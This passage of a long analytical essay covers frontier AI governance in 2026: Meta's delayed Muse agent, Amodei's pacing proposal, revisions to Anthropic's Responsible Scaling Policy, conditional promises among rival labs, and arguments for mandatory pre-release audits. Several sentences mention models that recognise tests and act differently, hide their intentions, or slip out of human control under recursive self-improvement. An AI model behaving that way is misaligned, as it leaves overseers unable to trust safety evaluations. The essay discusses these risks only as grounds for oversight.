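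Muse Spark gives Zuckerberg a second, perhaps better, example of restraint. Meta had built its reputation in AI on Llama, a family of models whose weights anyone could download, but it kept Muse Spark closed. Wang said the model had set off high-risk warnings early in training, particularly for biology, which made an open release untenable. Mint's *Mark Zuckerberg paid $14billion for Alexandr Wang's AI* reports this and concludes that the decision was not purely commercial, although a closed model is also easier to charge for.

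The outside scrutiny of Muse Spark was not entirely external. Meta's scientists tested the model with PropensityBench, a set of high-pressure scenarios. University of Maryland researchers developed it with the company Scale AI, according to the university's *UMD Framework Used to Test Safety of Meta's New AI Model*. Meta had bought roughly half of Scale AI in 2025 and hired Wang from it.

### Huang on engineering

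At Dreamforce, Huang argued that safety is an engineering problem more than a legal one. He said people can control AI systems because people build them, and ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026) reports that Zuckerberg agreed. Huang said a company should not release a product it is unsure about and should stop to fix any danger it finds, but that otherwise companies should "run as fast as they can". *Mark Zuckerberg says market forces can keep AI safe* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that Huang called the choice between speed and safety a "false choice".

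Nvidia's interest in fast growth is a reason to check Huang's claims, but much of his argument holds up. Filters, access controls and monitoring are engineering work, and a law can't make a classifier more accurate. Speed and safety can also improve together. Anthropic's newest filters block far fewer harmless requests than its old ones and, according to the company, protect just as well.

The step from "people built it" to "people can control it" is much weaker. Engineers specify how a bridge should carry its load before anyone builds it, but they find out how a model behaves by training it and then testing it, and a model that recognises a test may behave differently during it. Huang's release rule has a related weakness, because it relies on a company to notice and admit that it is unsure while a delay is costing it money. The rule also applies only at release, which is too late for the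 dangers that arise while a lab's own staff are using a model. Engineers would still have to do the safety work under a law, but the law could set whom they have to convince, and when.

### Inside knowledge and early rules

People who build a system tend to learn of its faults first. Many of the complaints Reuters found about Muse came from a group where Meta's employees report problems to the team that builds the agent. Hatheway (2026), in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*, strongly favours independent oversight, yet concedes that most researchers able to evaluate frontier systems work for the labs. Nearly 70% of new AI PhDs go straight to the private sector, which alarms Hatheway because a regulator without experts cannot enforce much. Huang's argument also rests on this concentration of experts in the labs. It means that labs have to do most of the safety work, though somebody else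 could still judge the result.

Labs can also change their practice in days, faster than any legislature. In late September a user complained of a strange message from Muse, and a member of Meta's team said they had fixed the glitch the day it arose. But quick fixes are not always complete. The employee who received the bank balances posted about them in November.

A stronger argument against early rules is that nobody yet knows what a good rule should require. Cotra writes that there are "no settled methods" for measuring whether a model might try to undermine human control. Labs publish scores on alignment tests, but outsiders can hardly tell whether training has merely taught the models to do well on those tests. If a legislature had copied Anthropic's preset tests into law in early 2024, labs might still be running them, even though Anthropic dropped them that October as a poor guide.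 Cotra's conclusion differs from Zuckerberg's. She wants labs to publish much more of their evidence so that standards can develop, and a law could require publication without prescribing any particular test.

The American government's first attempt to control releases gave sceptics of government rules more evidence. In the early summer of 2026 the Trump administration revoked public access to Anthropic's Fable, and OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to a small group of companies at the government's request. Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done* describes this as a licensing system in which "nobody knows what the requirements are". The government office with the relevant expertise had lost a new director within days of hiring him, and its staff were reportedly under orders to stop work. This is a fair warning about letting officials decide case by case, but a much weaker argument against a statute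 with a published standard. The newsletter's author, who once worked on AI policy in the White House, agrees that the risks are serious enough to warrant action.

Rules may also shut out smaller firms. Sriram Krishnan, who was then leaving his post as a White House adviser, objected to an agency that would require "a team of lawyers before you can get a model out", in an interview quoted in thezvi's *AI #176 Part 2*. The cost of lawyers and audits does not shrink in proportion to the company. If compliance cost $20 million a year, that would be 10% of the budget of a start-up that spends $200 million a year, but about 0.015% of the more than $130 billion that Meta expects to spend on chips and other infrastructure in 2026. The investor Michael Burry has asked whether established labs call for a slowdown partly because it would protect them from competitors. Lawmakers can remove most of the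 problem by exempting companies below a certain size, but the exemption would also cover a small company that trains a dangerous model.

### How much of the harm a lab bears

Zuckerberg's argument depends on the lab itself bearing enough of the harm it may cause. Let *H* be the expected harm that a delay would prevent, *C* the cost of the delay, and *s* the share of the harm that the lab would bear through lost customers and damages. A lab that considers only its own finances will delay when *sH* > *C*, but the delay is worthwhile for society as a whole whenever *H* > *C*.

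Suppose a delay costs a lab $500 million and prevents $2 billion of expected harm. The lab will delay if it would bear more than a quarter of that harm. If it would bear only a tenth, delaying saves it just $200 million, so it releases the model on time, even if nobody there is reckless, and society as a whole is $1.5 billion worse off.

A lab probably bears a high share of the damage from faults like Muse's, because the person whose holiday booking goes wrong is its customer. The share is lower when the victims are strangers. Someone seeking help with a biological weapon wants an agent that complies, so customer demand offers no protection there, and liability is the lab's only financial reason for care. Liability is also limited, because a company cannot pay more than it has. A lab worth $1 trillion that caused $10 trillion of damage could bear at most a tenth of it. Contracts can lower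 the share further. Muse's terms of service make users responsible for what the agent does, which is in tension with Zuckerberg's claim that liability keeps labs careful.

### A later product or slower research

The first objection to Zuckerberg's example is that Meta delayed a consumer product while its models kept improving. Amodei had asked labs to slow the growth of capabilities, above all recursive self-improvement. Between April and September, Meta released Muse Spark, Muse Spark 1.1 and a coding agent, and when Muse came out, it ran on what Meta called its most capable model to date. The delay may have protected Muse's users, but it didn't give anyone more time to study a stronger model before the next one arrived.

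In a Reuters report, Thomas sets Amodei's request beside Zuckerberg's reply that Meta has committed the "significant majority" of its computing power to serving people rather than racing towards recursive self-improvement. This is a better answer than the Muse delay, because automated research needs enormous amounts of computing power, and chips that are serving users cannot run experiments at the same time. Meta also has a commercial reason to keep the promise, because users bring in money sooner than research does.

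The pledge is loose, though. Zuckerberg gave no figure and did not say whether training the next model for Meta's customers counts as serving people. A limit on the share of computing power also does not limit the amount. A lab that reserves 30% for research and doubles its total computing power also doubles the amount it uses for research. Meta was also behind its rivals. In the spring its own employees preferred Anthropic's Claude for software work, and Wang admitted that Muse Spark trailed its rivals in coding, the skill that matters most for automating AI research. When a trailing lab holds back, it does little to slow the frontier unless the leaders do the same.

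Zuckerberg wants other labs to follow Meta. He praised the company for delaying Muse without asking anything of its competitors, but wrote in the same post that other labs could make the computing pledge too. TheWrap's *Meta AI Chief Warns Against Handing Over Society to Artificial Superintelligence* quotes Wang, who by November was describing this as a call for all labs to make the pledge. Wang also wrote that it was hard to imagine people keeping control over unconstrained recursive self-improvement, and that a good outcome probably required "the whole industry" to leave its "default path". If so, one careful lab is not enough, and somebody has to explain why the others would change course. The Free Press Journal's *'Humanity Should Not Surrender Control To AI'* notes that Wang did not say whether Meta itself was on the default path.

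## The case for acting now and seeking common rules

Wang left open why other labs would leave the default path. Dario Amodei's answer is that a careful lab can pull its rivals part of the way by example, and that common rules have to do the rest. In September Amodei set this out in three steps:

- Embedded evaluators. Each frontier lab admits them on a lasting basis. They check whether the lab keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help to assess how it trains its models as well as how the finished models behave.
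- Democratic coordination. Labs in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to unchecked progress, with government help where the law makes such agreements difficult.
- Global coordination. The United States and other democracies seek agreements with authoritarian governments, as far as they can verify them.

Anthropic committed itself only to the embedded evaluators, and asked governments to require the same of its rivals. Amodei does not insist on the order of the steps, but there is a good reason to begin with the evaluators. When a lab promises to slow down, its rivals cannot see whether it has done so. If independent evaluators already work inside every lab, they could check whether the labs are keeping to a later agreement.

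Amodei uses "pacing" to mean that a lab continues training and research but takes enough time to align and safeguard each model, and that outsiders confirm it has done so. He thinks even one or two extra years before models reach critical levels of ability could greatly reduce the risk, if researchers spend the time on alignment. He rejects a complete stop because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, people would lose the benefits, and he believes careful developers can build AI safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. thezvi objects that Amodei doesn't explain why he believes careful developers can build AI safely, or how Anthropic would discover that they can't. The objection matters because extra time helps only if competent people can use it to reduce the risk.

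### The race to the top

Amodei has tried to influence other companies by example since he co-founded Anthropic. The effect is clearest in hiring. Anthropic has recruited thousands of people, many of them drawn by its reputation for some responsible practice. Amodei asks these recruits to tell the companies they turned down that this practice was the reason. Once a few have done so, he writes, the other companies "almost without fail" become much more interested in it. Customers and the media sometimes have the same effect.

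If Anthropic publishes a way of shaping a model's behaviour or blocking misuse, a rival can adopt it without repeating the research. Detailed public accounts of risk also help outsiders ask better questions of every lab.

Bau (2026), in *Dario's Weird Race to the Top*, understood the phrase differently, as building the most powerful AI first so that a safety-conscious lab sets the norms. Amodei denies that it means rushing to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI. But he admits there is a tension, because the leading company influences the others most and also speeds up the whole field. He says a company that is behind can still influence the others, though less. thezvi concludes that running both races is a bad tradeoff if even the best lab's safety practice is inadequate. thezvi also suspects that some recruits cite a practice mainly to fit in at Anthropic, which would mislead rivals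 about what attracts talent.

There is decent evidence that labs copy one another. According to Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted safety frameworks broadly similar to its own within months of its first one in 2023. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund of GovAI, an AI governance research institute, count 11 other companies with such frameworks and note that these became a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union. Some companies also built filters like Anthropic's to guard against biological weapons. In September, Altman promised to match the embedded evaluators on the day Amodei announced them.

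But a lab can take these measures without falling behind its rivals. Let *r* be what a measure earns a lab in recruits, customers and reputation, *c* its direct cost, and *g* what the lab loses by falling behind rivals that do not take it. A lab that considers only its own interest will act alone when *r* > *c* + *g*. Suppose a new filter costs $50 million, earns $80 million and does not set the lab back against its rivals. Labs will adopt it without a law. Now suppose a six-month delay has the same cost and earnings, but the lab loses $2 billion by falling behind. A self-interested lab will not delay alone. If every lab has to delay, *g* falls to nearly nothing and the delay pays for itself. This is roughly why Amodei expects some measures to spread by example and wants rules for others.

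### Where Altman and Hassabis differ

Two days after endorsing Amodei's essay, Altman published a longer thread. Exame's *Podemos perder o controle para a IA se corrida superar segurança* (2026) reports that he wants progress to be slower than it could be, though still fast. He fears both that people could lose control to AI and that one person or company could use a very powerful AI to impose its views on everyone else. According to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for ‘Pacing’ AI Development* (2026), Altman accepted that the shift towards safety would have drawbacks, but thought that keeping the public's confidence justified them.

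Altman differs from Amodei mainly over how much companies need permission for. He supports uniform federal safety rules but thinks companies should not wait for a law or an antitrust exemption, as ynet's *אחרי סוף השבוע המטורף* reports. He thinks they most need the government in dealing with other countries. OpenAI had begun to write a safety case, an argument for why a training run could go ahead and what monitoring it would need, before any run likely to raise a model's abilities sharply. In August it had stopped much of its development work for two weeks after the Hugging Face break-in.

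David Sacks, a senior technology adviser to President Trump, used the same argument against the companies, writing that if they really want to slow down, they should do it without asking permission. That is a good answer to a lab that asks for help with a two-week halt, but a weaker one to Amodei, who hopes to gain a year or two. A lab that stopped alone for that long would probably no longer be at the frontier when it resumed.

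The four men who seemed to agree in September had each endorsed something different. Hassabis wrote that the details of Amodei's plan needed work but that "the direction is correct", according to Hindustan Times' *After Musk and Altman, Google DeepMind founder backs Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*. He did not promise to let evaluators into Google DeepMind. Infobae's *Los cuatro jefes de la IA ya coinciden en frenar* (2026) points out that he referred instead to his July proposal for a standards body funded by the industry and supervised by the federal government. That body would inspect companies from outside, whereas Amodei would have each company hire an inspector to work inside it. Musk wrote only that Amodei was right, without saying about what.

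### Five principles for a law

Amodei published his five-part outline for a law on 30 November. Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), a column hostile to the plan, and Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) give the details between them:

- A lab would have to assess the risks of a new frontier model before training it or using it internally, and would have to disclose serious incidents. It could show the most sensitive material to evaluators or regulators without publishing it.
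- Government agencies, or testers they license, would examine models for dangers in biology, cybersecurity, loss of control and other matters of national security. The government could block a release, and also training or internal use, through a defined procedure.
- Frontier labs would have to admit embedded evaluators.
- A speed limit would prevent labs from using a powerful new model to develop its successors for a time, possibly 60 to 90 days.
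- Labs would have to meet safety thresholds before advancing their models further.

The proposal covers work inside the lab, which fits the dangers better than a check at release would. Anthropic has already adopted a 14-day version of the speed limit, according to Punto Informatico's *Anthropic rallenta lo sviluppo dei modelli e chiede una legge*. A law might impose a wait four to six times as long. Presumably Amodei thinks Anthropic can manage the shorter wait alone and would accept the longer one only if its rivals had to wait too.

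Amodei also wants any federal law to be a minimum that states can exceed. Compliance would not protect a careless lab from lawsuits. thezvi quotes him as disagreeing with the view, close to Zuckerberg's, that liability alone is enough. thezvi also quotes him as writing that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution".

Small companies would probably avoid most of this. Anthropic's June federal proposal applied only to developers that trained a model with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations and either earned over $500 million a year from AI or spent over $1 billion a year on AI research. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* describes these limits. If the new law kept them, Krishnan's complaint about start-ups needing a team of lawyers would mostly no longer apply.

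It is less clear how a law would make a reluctant lab do the work well. thezvi doubts that anyone could specify a risk report that Meta or xAI couldn't easily game if they wanted to, and notes that Anthropic itself keeps one framework to satisfy California's law and another for its actual policy. An inspector with the power to reject reports would help, but someone would still have to decide what a good report contains.

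### What Anthropic promised in 2023

Nine months before the November essay, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy was already based on the same division between acting alone and acting together. The first version, from September 2023, was much simpler. It sorted safeguards into AI Safety Levels, each stricter than the one below. When a model reached a certain ability, Anthropic had to have the matching safeguards. If it could not get them ready in time, it would pause training and release.

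Anthropic defined the lower safety levels in detail and left the upper ones mostly undefined. It already suspected that no single company could meet the requirements of the highest levels, such as keeping hostile states from misusing its models. It hoped that governments would see the danger and help by the time models became capable enough to need those levels.

The promise always included a way out, which Anthropic broadened and then rewrote. The table draws on Williams and Freund and on Anthropic's record of changes.

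| Version | If safeguards fall short | Effect of rivals' conduct |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0, September 2023 | Pause | Anthropic may loosen its limits in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless bad actor about to cause a catastrophe |
| 2.0, October 2024 | Pause | It may lower its safeguards if a rival passes a threshold, or is about to, without equivalent ones; it must then press the US government to act |
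| 3.0, February 2026 | No promise to pause in general; it explains in a risk report why it is going ahead | It promises stronger safeguards, and sometimes delay, if it has a clear lead or its rivals are demonstrably careful |
| 3.1, April 2026 | The same, with a statement that it remains free to pause | The same |

Parts of the original plan worked. To meet AI Safety Level 3, which Anthropic activated in May 2025, its engineers built classifiers that block help with chemical and biological weapons. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite of the policy at Anthropic, thinks the company would not have made the classifiers so hard to get around without something like it. The work involved many departments whose staff had other priorities, and a public goal gave them a reason to cooperate (Karnofsky (2026), in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*).

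Anthropic had expected that when a model crossed a threshold, the evidence would be strong enough to alarm governments and other labs into acting. Instead, it ended up in what it calls a "zone of ambiguity". Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer show that the risk was low, but it could not show from these tests that the risk was high either. It supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, but the results were ambiguous, and stronger models are available by the time such a study ends.

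### What version 3.0 changed

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, was the first version to separate the company's own plans from its recommendations for the industry. Whatever its rivals do, Anthropic will keep its existing protections against chemical and biological weapons, publish risk reports, and maintain a Frontier Safety Roadmap. The roadmap lists goals on which Anthropic publicly grades itself, though it does not treat them as hard commitments. By early April, Anthropic had met two of these goals.

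Anthropic moved the standard of security good enough to resist hostile states into the recommendations. It justified the split with the collective action problem, arguing that a careful developer that paused alone would lose its ability to do safety research and that the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. Anthropic conceded that this situation had not yet arisen.

Karnofsky, speaking for himself and not for Anthropic, gives more practical reasons. The old upper levels implied protecting a model's weights from attack by states. Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance that models would become capable enough to require this within two years. He saw no way to achieve it that fast without stopping development, perhaps for years, or doing something similarly drastic. He argues that an unreachable target does not make people work harder, just as a runner does not benefit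 from chasing the world record instead of a personal best.

The old rule also affected how Anthropic judged its own models. If staff declared that a model had crossed one of the upper thresholds, the policy would have required a pause or slowdown that could badly damage the company. Karnofsky felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that models fell short of the thresholds, or that the safeguards were on track. He does not think this led Anthropic to make unreasonable judgements. Still, his admission is unusually frank for an insider, and it counts against any framework, including a strict law, under which a company measures the danger of its own models and bears the losses if it finds them dangerous.

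He thinks a pause by Anthropic alone would also have been a poor way to raise the alarm. Unless the company could prove that the danger was high, others would have thought it deluded, and its rivals would have found it easier to raise money and recruit. He adds that the leader in a race can most credibly offer a draw. He does not rule out a future pause by one company, but he declines to promise one because he does not trust anyone to specify now when it would help.

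### Promises about rivals

Appendix A of the policy contains what Anthropic does promise with its competitors in mind. It refers to "highly capable" models, meaning roughly those that reach the threshold for automated research. There are three cases, which Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) keeps unchanged from February:

| Situation | What Anthropic promises | Will it delay? |
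|---|---|---|
| It has such a model, or soon will, and clear evidence that no competitor soon will | A strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained | Yes, until it has the argument or no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| It has strong evidence that all competitors with such models, or about to have them, can make strong arguments of this kind | To match or exceed their overall reduction of risk | Yes, until it can |
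| A competitor has a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost | A significant effort to match it | Not necessarily |

Anthropic has not promised to delay in the most likely situation, where several labs are close together and one of them is careless or merely secretive. Its second promise is hard to trigger because it applies only if all relevant competitors can show that their models are safe. Suppose there are four such competitors, and each has an 80% chance of being able to show this. If the chances are independent, all four can do so only 41% of the time. Adding another lab to the frontier, even a careful one, makes the condition harder to meet, which is odd for a safety promise.

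Anthropic changed the surrounding text in April, after readers asked whether it still considered itself free to pause. It added that it may take cautionary action in other circumstances and would "strongly consider" pausing to make its models safer. The company called this a clarification, which is accurate because the change adds no duty to pause. In July it also specified that the automated-research threshold is not crossed if AI only offsets a slowdown from other causes and the overall pace of progress stays level, even if progress would have been far slower without AI.

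These details became more important in November, when Anthropic declared it had met that threshold. The promises to delay now depend mostly on what the company can find out about its rivals. Karnofsky warned that finding this out would be very hard, particularly for models a rival is still training or using only internally. He sees the commitments more as a signal of intentions than as a solution to the coordination problem, and expects them to do little harm or good as written.

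### When a condition becomes a way of waiting

Other labs have also tied their safeguards to what rivals do. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework let the company adjust its requirements if another frontier developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI first had to confirm that the danger had really changed, announce the adjustment, and judge that it would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also had to keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of February 2025 presented its measures as recommendations for the industry as a whole and warned that the company's own adoption might depend on whether others adopted similar measures.

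Suppose two labs must each decide whether to hold back a model for six months. Each would most like to sell while the other holds back. Its second choice is for both to hold back, its third is for both to sell, and its last is to hold back alone. Without any promise, each does better by selling, whatever the other does. If each promises to hold back provided the other verifiably does the same, neither risks holding back alone, so restraint becomes possible. But both can keep selling without breaking their promises, because neither condition has been met. Someone still has to propose a start date and check that both labs keep to it.

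Conditional promises also work only if the labs prefer joint restraint to a race, and Karnofsky doubts that all of them do. He thinks some companies not far behind the frontier would treat a rival's pause as an opportunity. He says he does not see the race as a coordination problem, although Anthropic's policy cites a collective action problem to justify the February changes. If he is right, conditional promises will not bring in the unwilling companies, and only a binding rule can. Zuckerberg's public refusal to join a coordinated slowdown suggests that Karnofsky has a point, even if Zuckerberg would describe his motives differently.

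When the facts are uncertain, a lab's safeguards also depend on how its policy words the conditions for changing them. Williams and Freund observe that Anthropic's old policy started from strong safeguards and let the company lower them if rivals were careless. Its new policy starts from weaker safeguards and adds stronger ones if rivals are careful or if Anthropic has a clear lead. The two policies could lead to similar results if labs had perfect information. But labs know little about one another, and when the evidence is unclear, the old policy kept the strong safeguards while the new one keeps the weaker ones. OpenAI's 2025 clause was the older, more protective kind.

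A conditional commitment amounts to waiting when the lab keeps to the weaker option until it has evidence it is unlikely to get, and does little to make that evidence available. Appendix A alone comes close to this. Anthropic's other actions count in its favour. Embedded evaluators could eventually supply the missing evidence about rivals if other labs admitted them too, and the law Amodei has proposed would require those labs to admit them.

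### Did Anthropic drop its promise because of the cost?

Tech Trenches' critique, *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford*, calls the promise to pause the only commitment in the company's 2023 policy that really bound it. Anthropic was worth around $4 billion when it made that promise. By November 2026 it had gone public at a valuation of about $1.5 trillion, and a pause would have cost its owners far more.

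The timing gives the critics some support. On 10 February 2026 Anthropic wrote that it was becoming harder to rule out with confidence that its models had reached the nearer of two thresholds for automated research. Crossing it would have obliged the company to explain how it had dealt with the risks from misaligned models. Two weeks later, version 3.0 removed both the threshold and the obligation. However, Anthropic had just voluntarily published a report on the sabotage risks of its newest model, so this duty was probably not the one it feared. The more demanding duties came with higher thresholds, which Anthropic expected to reach later.

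Karnofsky says he had been pressing for the rewrite since February 2025, so it was probably not a last-minute attempt to escape a promise. But neither he nor Anthropic denies that the burden of keeping the promise was a reason for the change. They argue that it was a good reason, because the world would have gained little from the sacrifice. The critics are therefore right about the motive, and the dispute is about whether a safety promise should still hold once keeping it proves burdensome. Most people would say it should, because promises are meant for that situation.

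The reply is that a promise one company cannot keep misleads the public. A legislator who believes that labs will stop on their own when models become dangerous has less reason to pass a law. Karnofsky does not believe that any frontier company would pause for long because of such a policy, and he wants regulators to know that. Williams and Freund first viewed version 3.0 negatively but grew more positive, largely for this reason. Anthropic could have kept the promise and fallen behind, or kept it and later used the exit clause, which would have tempted it to play down the added risk. Williams and Freund prefer an open change with more published information in exchange.

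## The case for binding rules as the standard

Critics of the labs draw a harsher conclusion than Karnofsky from the weakness of voluntary promises to pause. They argue that if a lab will not stop itself when stopping is expensive, someone else needs the power to stop it. In *Why AI safety requires more than industry self-regulation*, Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the US Federal Communications Commission, wants labs' decisions to serve the public interest and does not think self-regulation can ensure this. Two years earlier, in Brookings' *With AI, we need both competition and safety*, he and Blair Levin wrote that without enforceable standards for everyone, some companies would cut corners for profit and the rest of society would bear the consequences.

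Amodei now wants a law too, so he and his critics disagree mainly about who should write it and how much to trust labs until it exists. Karpf believes Amodei is sincere, but notes that his proposals would all benefit Anthropic and the company could revise them when they got in its way. On this view, having good intentions does not entitle anyone to set the pace for everyone else.

### An audit before release

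The most concrete proposal is a mandatory safety audit, which a frontier model would have to pass before its developer could release it. It has four elements:

- A standard. A public body sets the level of safety that a model must reach, so a lab cannot lower it when a rival gets ahead.
- An independent audit. The lab supplies the evidence, and people it does not control check the evidence against the standard.
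- Power to block. The lab may not release a model that fails.
- Incident reporting. After release, the lab must report serious failures, so that the regulator can withdraw its approval or correct a standard that missed something.

Each element works poorly without the others. If nobody can block a release, a lab can publish an unfavorable audit and sell the model anyway. If officials can block a release but have no published standard, the outcome depends on bargaining. In *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*, Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026) note that informal negotiations ended the June restrictions on Anthropic's newest models within weeks. They want Congress to create an expert agency that enforces safety testing.

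Anthropic's June proposal is similar, but would let the government block a release only over cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control or automated research. It also calls for safeguards against political favouritism. Amodei said that in earlier years Anthropic had asked only for disclosure rules because nobody knew what form the dangers would take, and a detailed law might have missed them.

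Critics give three main reasons for binding rules. They often don't distinguish between these reasons, but someone can accept one and reject the others.

### A say in the size of the risk

The argument from legitimacy is that people exposed to a risk should have a say in how large it is. In October Altman told Politico that "the world should accept some bad things happening" in return for the benefits of AI. The Los Angeles Times' *Of course the government should regulate AI* (2026) quotes the remark and asks whether people like Altman should decide that tradeoff. He may be right about the tradeoff. Societies accept road deaths because cars are useful, but they set speed limits through governments that voters can replace.

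Gabriela Ramos, a former UNESCO official who worked on its recommendation on AI ethics, objects in *What Amodei’s call for an AI pause gets wrong* to companies deciding alone how much risk society should accept. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) adds that a rich country might withstand damage that would be catastrophic in a poorer one. It cites a survey in which 51% to 78% of AI experts agreed that third parties should set the limits. Labs may not ask the public at all. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one developer a score of zero on this measure because it found no sign that the developer had consulted the public or regulators about acceptable risk.

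*Corporations Constituting Intelligence* (Abiri, 2026) makes the argument by examining Claude's "constitution", the 79-page document that sets out the values Anthropic wants its models to have. Abiri, a law professor, praises the document's seriousness and openness, but argues that "the rest of us were not consulted" and that publishing a decision does not give the public authority over it.

Anthropic showed in 2023 that consultation was possible when it helped invite about 1,000 Americans, chosen to represent the population, to contribute principles for a model. Their list overlapped with Anthropic's by roughly half. A model trained on the public's list showed less bias on nine social dimensions than one trained on Anthropic's, and did equally well on language and reasoning tasks. Abiri complains that the 2026 constitution does not mention the experiment. The results show that the public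 would have chosen different principles, though not that its principles were better overall. Setting a capability threshold involves a similar choice of values, because tests that estimate a danger cannot determine how much of it people should tolerate.

The case for binding rules applies even to a lab that behaves well. In February 2026 the Pentagon demanded that it be able to use Claude for any lawful purpose, and Anthropic refused to allow fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. Abiri gives the company credit for refusing, but thinks such questions should not depend on one chief executive's courage.

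The same case is a problem for Abiri, because here the public authority wanted fewer limits than the company did. Americans also elected Trump, who rejects most regulation of AI. Supporters of binding rules can reply that he does not represent the public's view on this issue. According to Lawfare, 80% of American adults want the government to regulate AI safety even if progress slows. But the polling question is too broad to show legislators which rules people would accept, and people in other countries face the risk but cannot vote in American elections.

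### Judging one's own product

A lab has a conflict of interest when it judges a model that it wants to sell. Financial Express' *AI's safety reckoning* (2026) argues that AI companies cannot be "racers, rule-makers, and referees" at once.

Staff can reach too favourable a verdict without lying. Suppose a dangerous model has a 20% chance of passing any one reasonable test, and staff run five independent tests. The chance that it passes at least one is 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67%. If the staff can find honest reasons to trust the most reassuring result, they will often approve a model that a single test chosen in advance would probably have caught. Karnofsky describes pressure to find that models fell short of Anthropic's thresholds. His account is good evidence that the incentive is real, since he worked there and defends the company's judgements.

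Outside evaluators do not automatically remove the conflict. Amodei compares embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks. Karpf replies that banks admit supervisors because the government requires it and can impose heavy fines. Without that backing, he expects evaluators to be more like Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited Enron before the energy company's fraud came to light. Pay is also a problem. Karpf has seen Anthropic advertise entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year, so an evaluator earning a fifth of that at the next desk has a strong reason to apply.

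A law that lets each lab choose and pay its auditor would therefore preserve much of the conflict. A regulator could instead assign the auditors and pay them from a levy on all labs. But regulators have their own incentives. Officials who approve a model that causes a disaster will get the blame, while few people will notice the benefits lost when officials reject a safe one.

### One careless lab

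The third argument is that the least careful lab can account for most of the risk. Suppose four labs each have a 0.1% chance of causing a catastrophe in a given year, and a fifth has a 5% chance. If the chances are independent, the probability of at least one catastrophe is about 5.4%. If the four careful labs halve their risk, the total falls only to 5.2%. If a law instead cuts the fifth lab's risk to 1%, the total falls to 1.4%. These figures are invented, but they show why a race to the top may do little good if the least careful lab doesn't join it.

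Nuclear power offers a precedent. After the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, American nuclear companies realised that one bad operator could destroy public confidence in all of them, and created an institute through which their experts inspected one another's plants. The Los Angeles Times op-ed *There's precedent for regulating AI. Look to nuclear power* (2026), by a member of the institute's advisory board, credits the institute with making the industry safer. It recommends a similar body for AI, so it supports common rules more than government ones. It also warns that the plan will fail unless all the big companies join. Zuckerberg's refusal makes full participation unlikely without a law.

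Even a national law does not reach every firm with lax safety practices, but that is a weak reason to leave the labs it can reach unregulated. An American statute would not bind a Chinese lab training models in China, and China has rejected calls to slow down. Steven Koonin argues in a Hoover Institution paper that governments can regulate uses of AI much more easily than its development, because the knowledge is public, computing power is for sale and no country controls what others build.

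The three arguments call for different laws. An enforceable common standard would restrain the careless lab even if the industry wrote it. The conflict of interest would go away only if someone without a stake in the product applied the standard. Abiri would still object unless the public also had authority over the standard's content. A person who worries only about careless competitors could therefore accept Hassabis's industry-funded body, but Abiri could not.

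### The comparison with aircraft and medicines

Companies cannot sell a new type of airliner or a new medicine in the United States until a regulator approves it. *Certified Safe* (2024), which proposes a similar system for frontier AI, describes how approval of medicines began. In 1937 an American company sold a liquid version of a common drug after checking its flavour, appearance and smell, but not whether it was poisonous. The liquid contained a toxic chemical used in antifreeze, and more than 100 people died. The next year Congress required companies to submit evidence of safety before selling a new drug.

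Such a system mainly shifts the burden of proof. When the evidence is unclear, a lab that judges its own model may release it, but a lab that needs approval has to wait. An industry can also stay healthy when approval is required. American airlines operate more than ten million flights a year, and *Certified Safe* reports only two deaths in commercial aviation from 2010 until its publication in 2024.

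Under its scheme, a lab planning to train a model with more than a set amount of computing power would first apply for permission. It would describe the model, estimate how its abilities would develop, and show that security and safety measures were in place. During training, the regulator would list the conditions for release, and the lab would propose an experiment to test each one. After training, the lab would run the experiments and the regulator would verify the results. Approval would come with conditions on deployment and continued monitoring.

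AI fits this pattern badly in some respects, most seriously because nobody has good enough tests for every danger. In 1937 an outside laboratory found the poison as soon as it looked, so the law only had to make companies run a test that already existed. No comparable test can establish whether a model is hiding its intentions, and a model may act differently when it detects that it is being tested. Supporters can plausibly reply that a legal duty would push labs to invest in better tests, but until those tests exist, a regulator would have to block every strong model or rely on judgement, much as labs do now. Approval seems more workable for biological and cyber misuse, where testers at least know which skills to look for.

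Speed is another difficulty. According to Anthropic, a drug typically takes seven to eight years to get through the American or European system. Anthropic released Mythos 5.2 seven months after announcing Mythos Preview. Labs also adjust filters after release, so requiring approval for every change would delay repairs. Regulators could allow routine fixes and review only changes that might increase the danger, but they would still need many skilled people. Ramos points out that Trump's executive order asks companies to give the government access to new models for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive them, and that using such a short period well would take a lot of public expertise.

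The comparison with drugs is also misleading about when the danger begins. An experimental drug does nothing until someone takes it, but an unreleased model may already be writing code and running experiments for its developer. Observer's *Dario Amodei Wants to Pace A.I* (2026) uses the comparison to argue that labs should keep developing at full speed and face stronger checks only before release, which could be after that use had begun. *Certified Safe* lists unauthorised internal use among the main obstacles to enforcement, so its scheme begins before training.

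### Do strict rules protect large firms?

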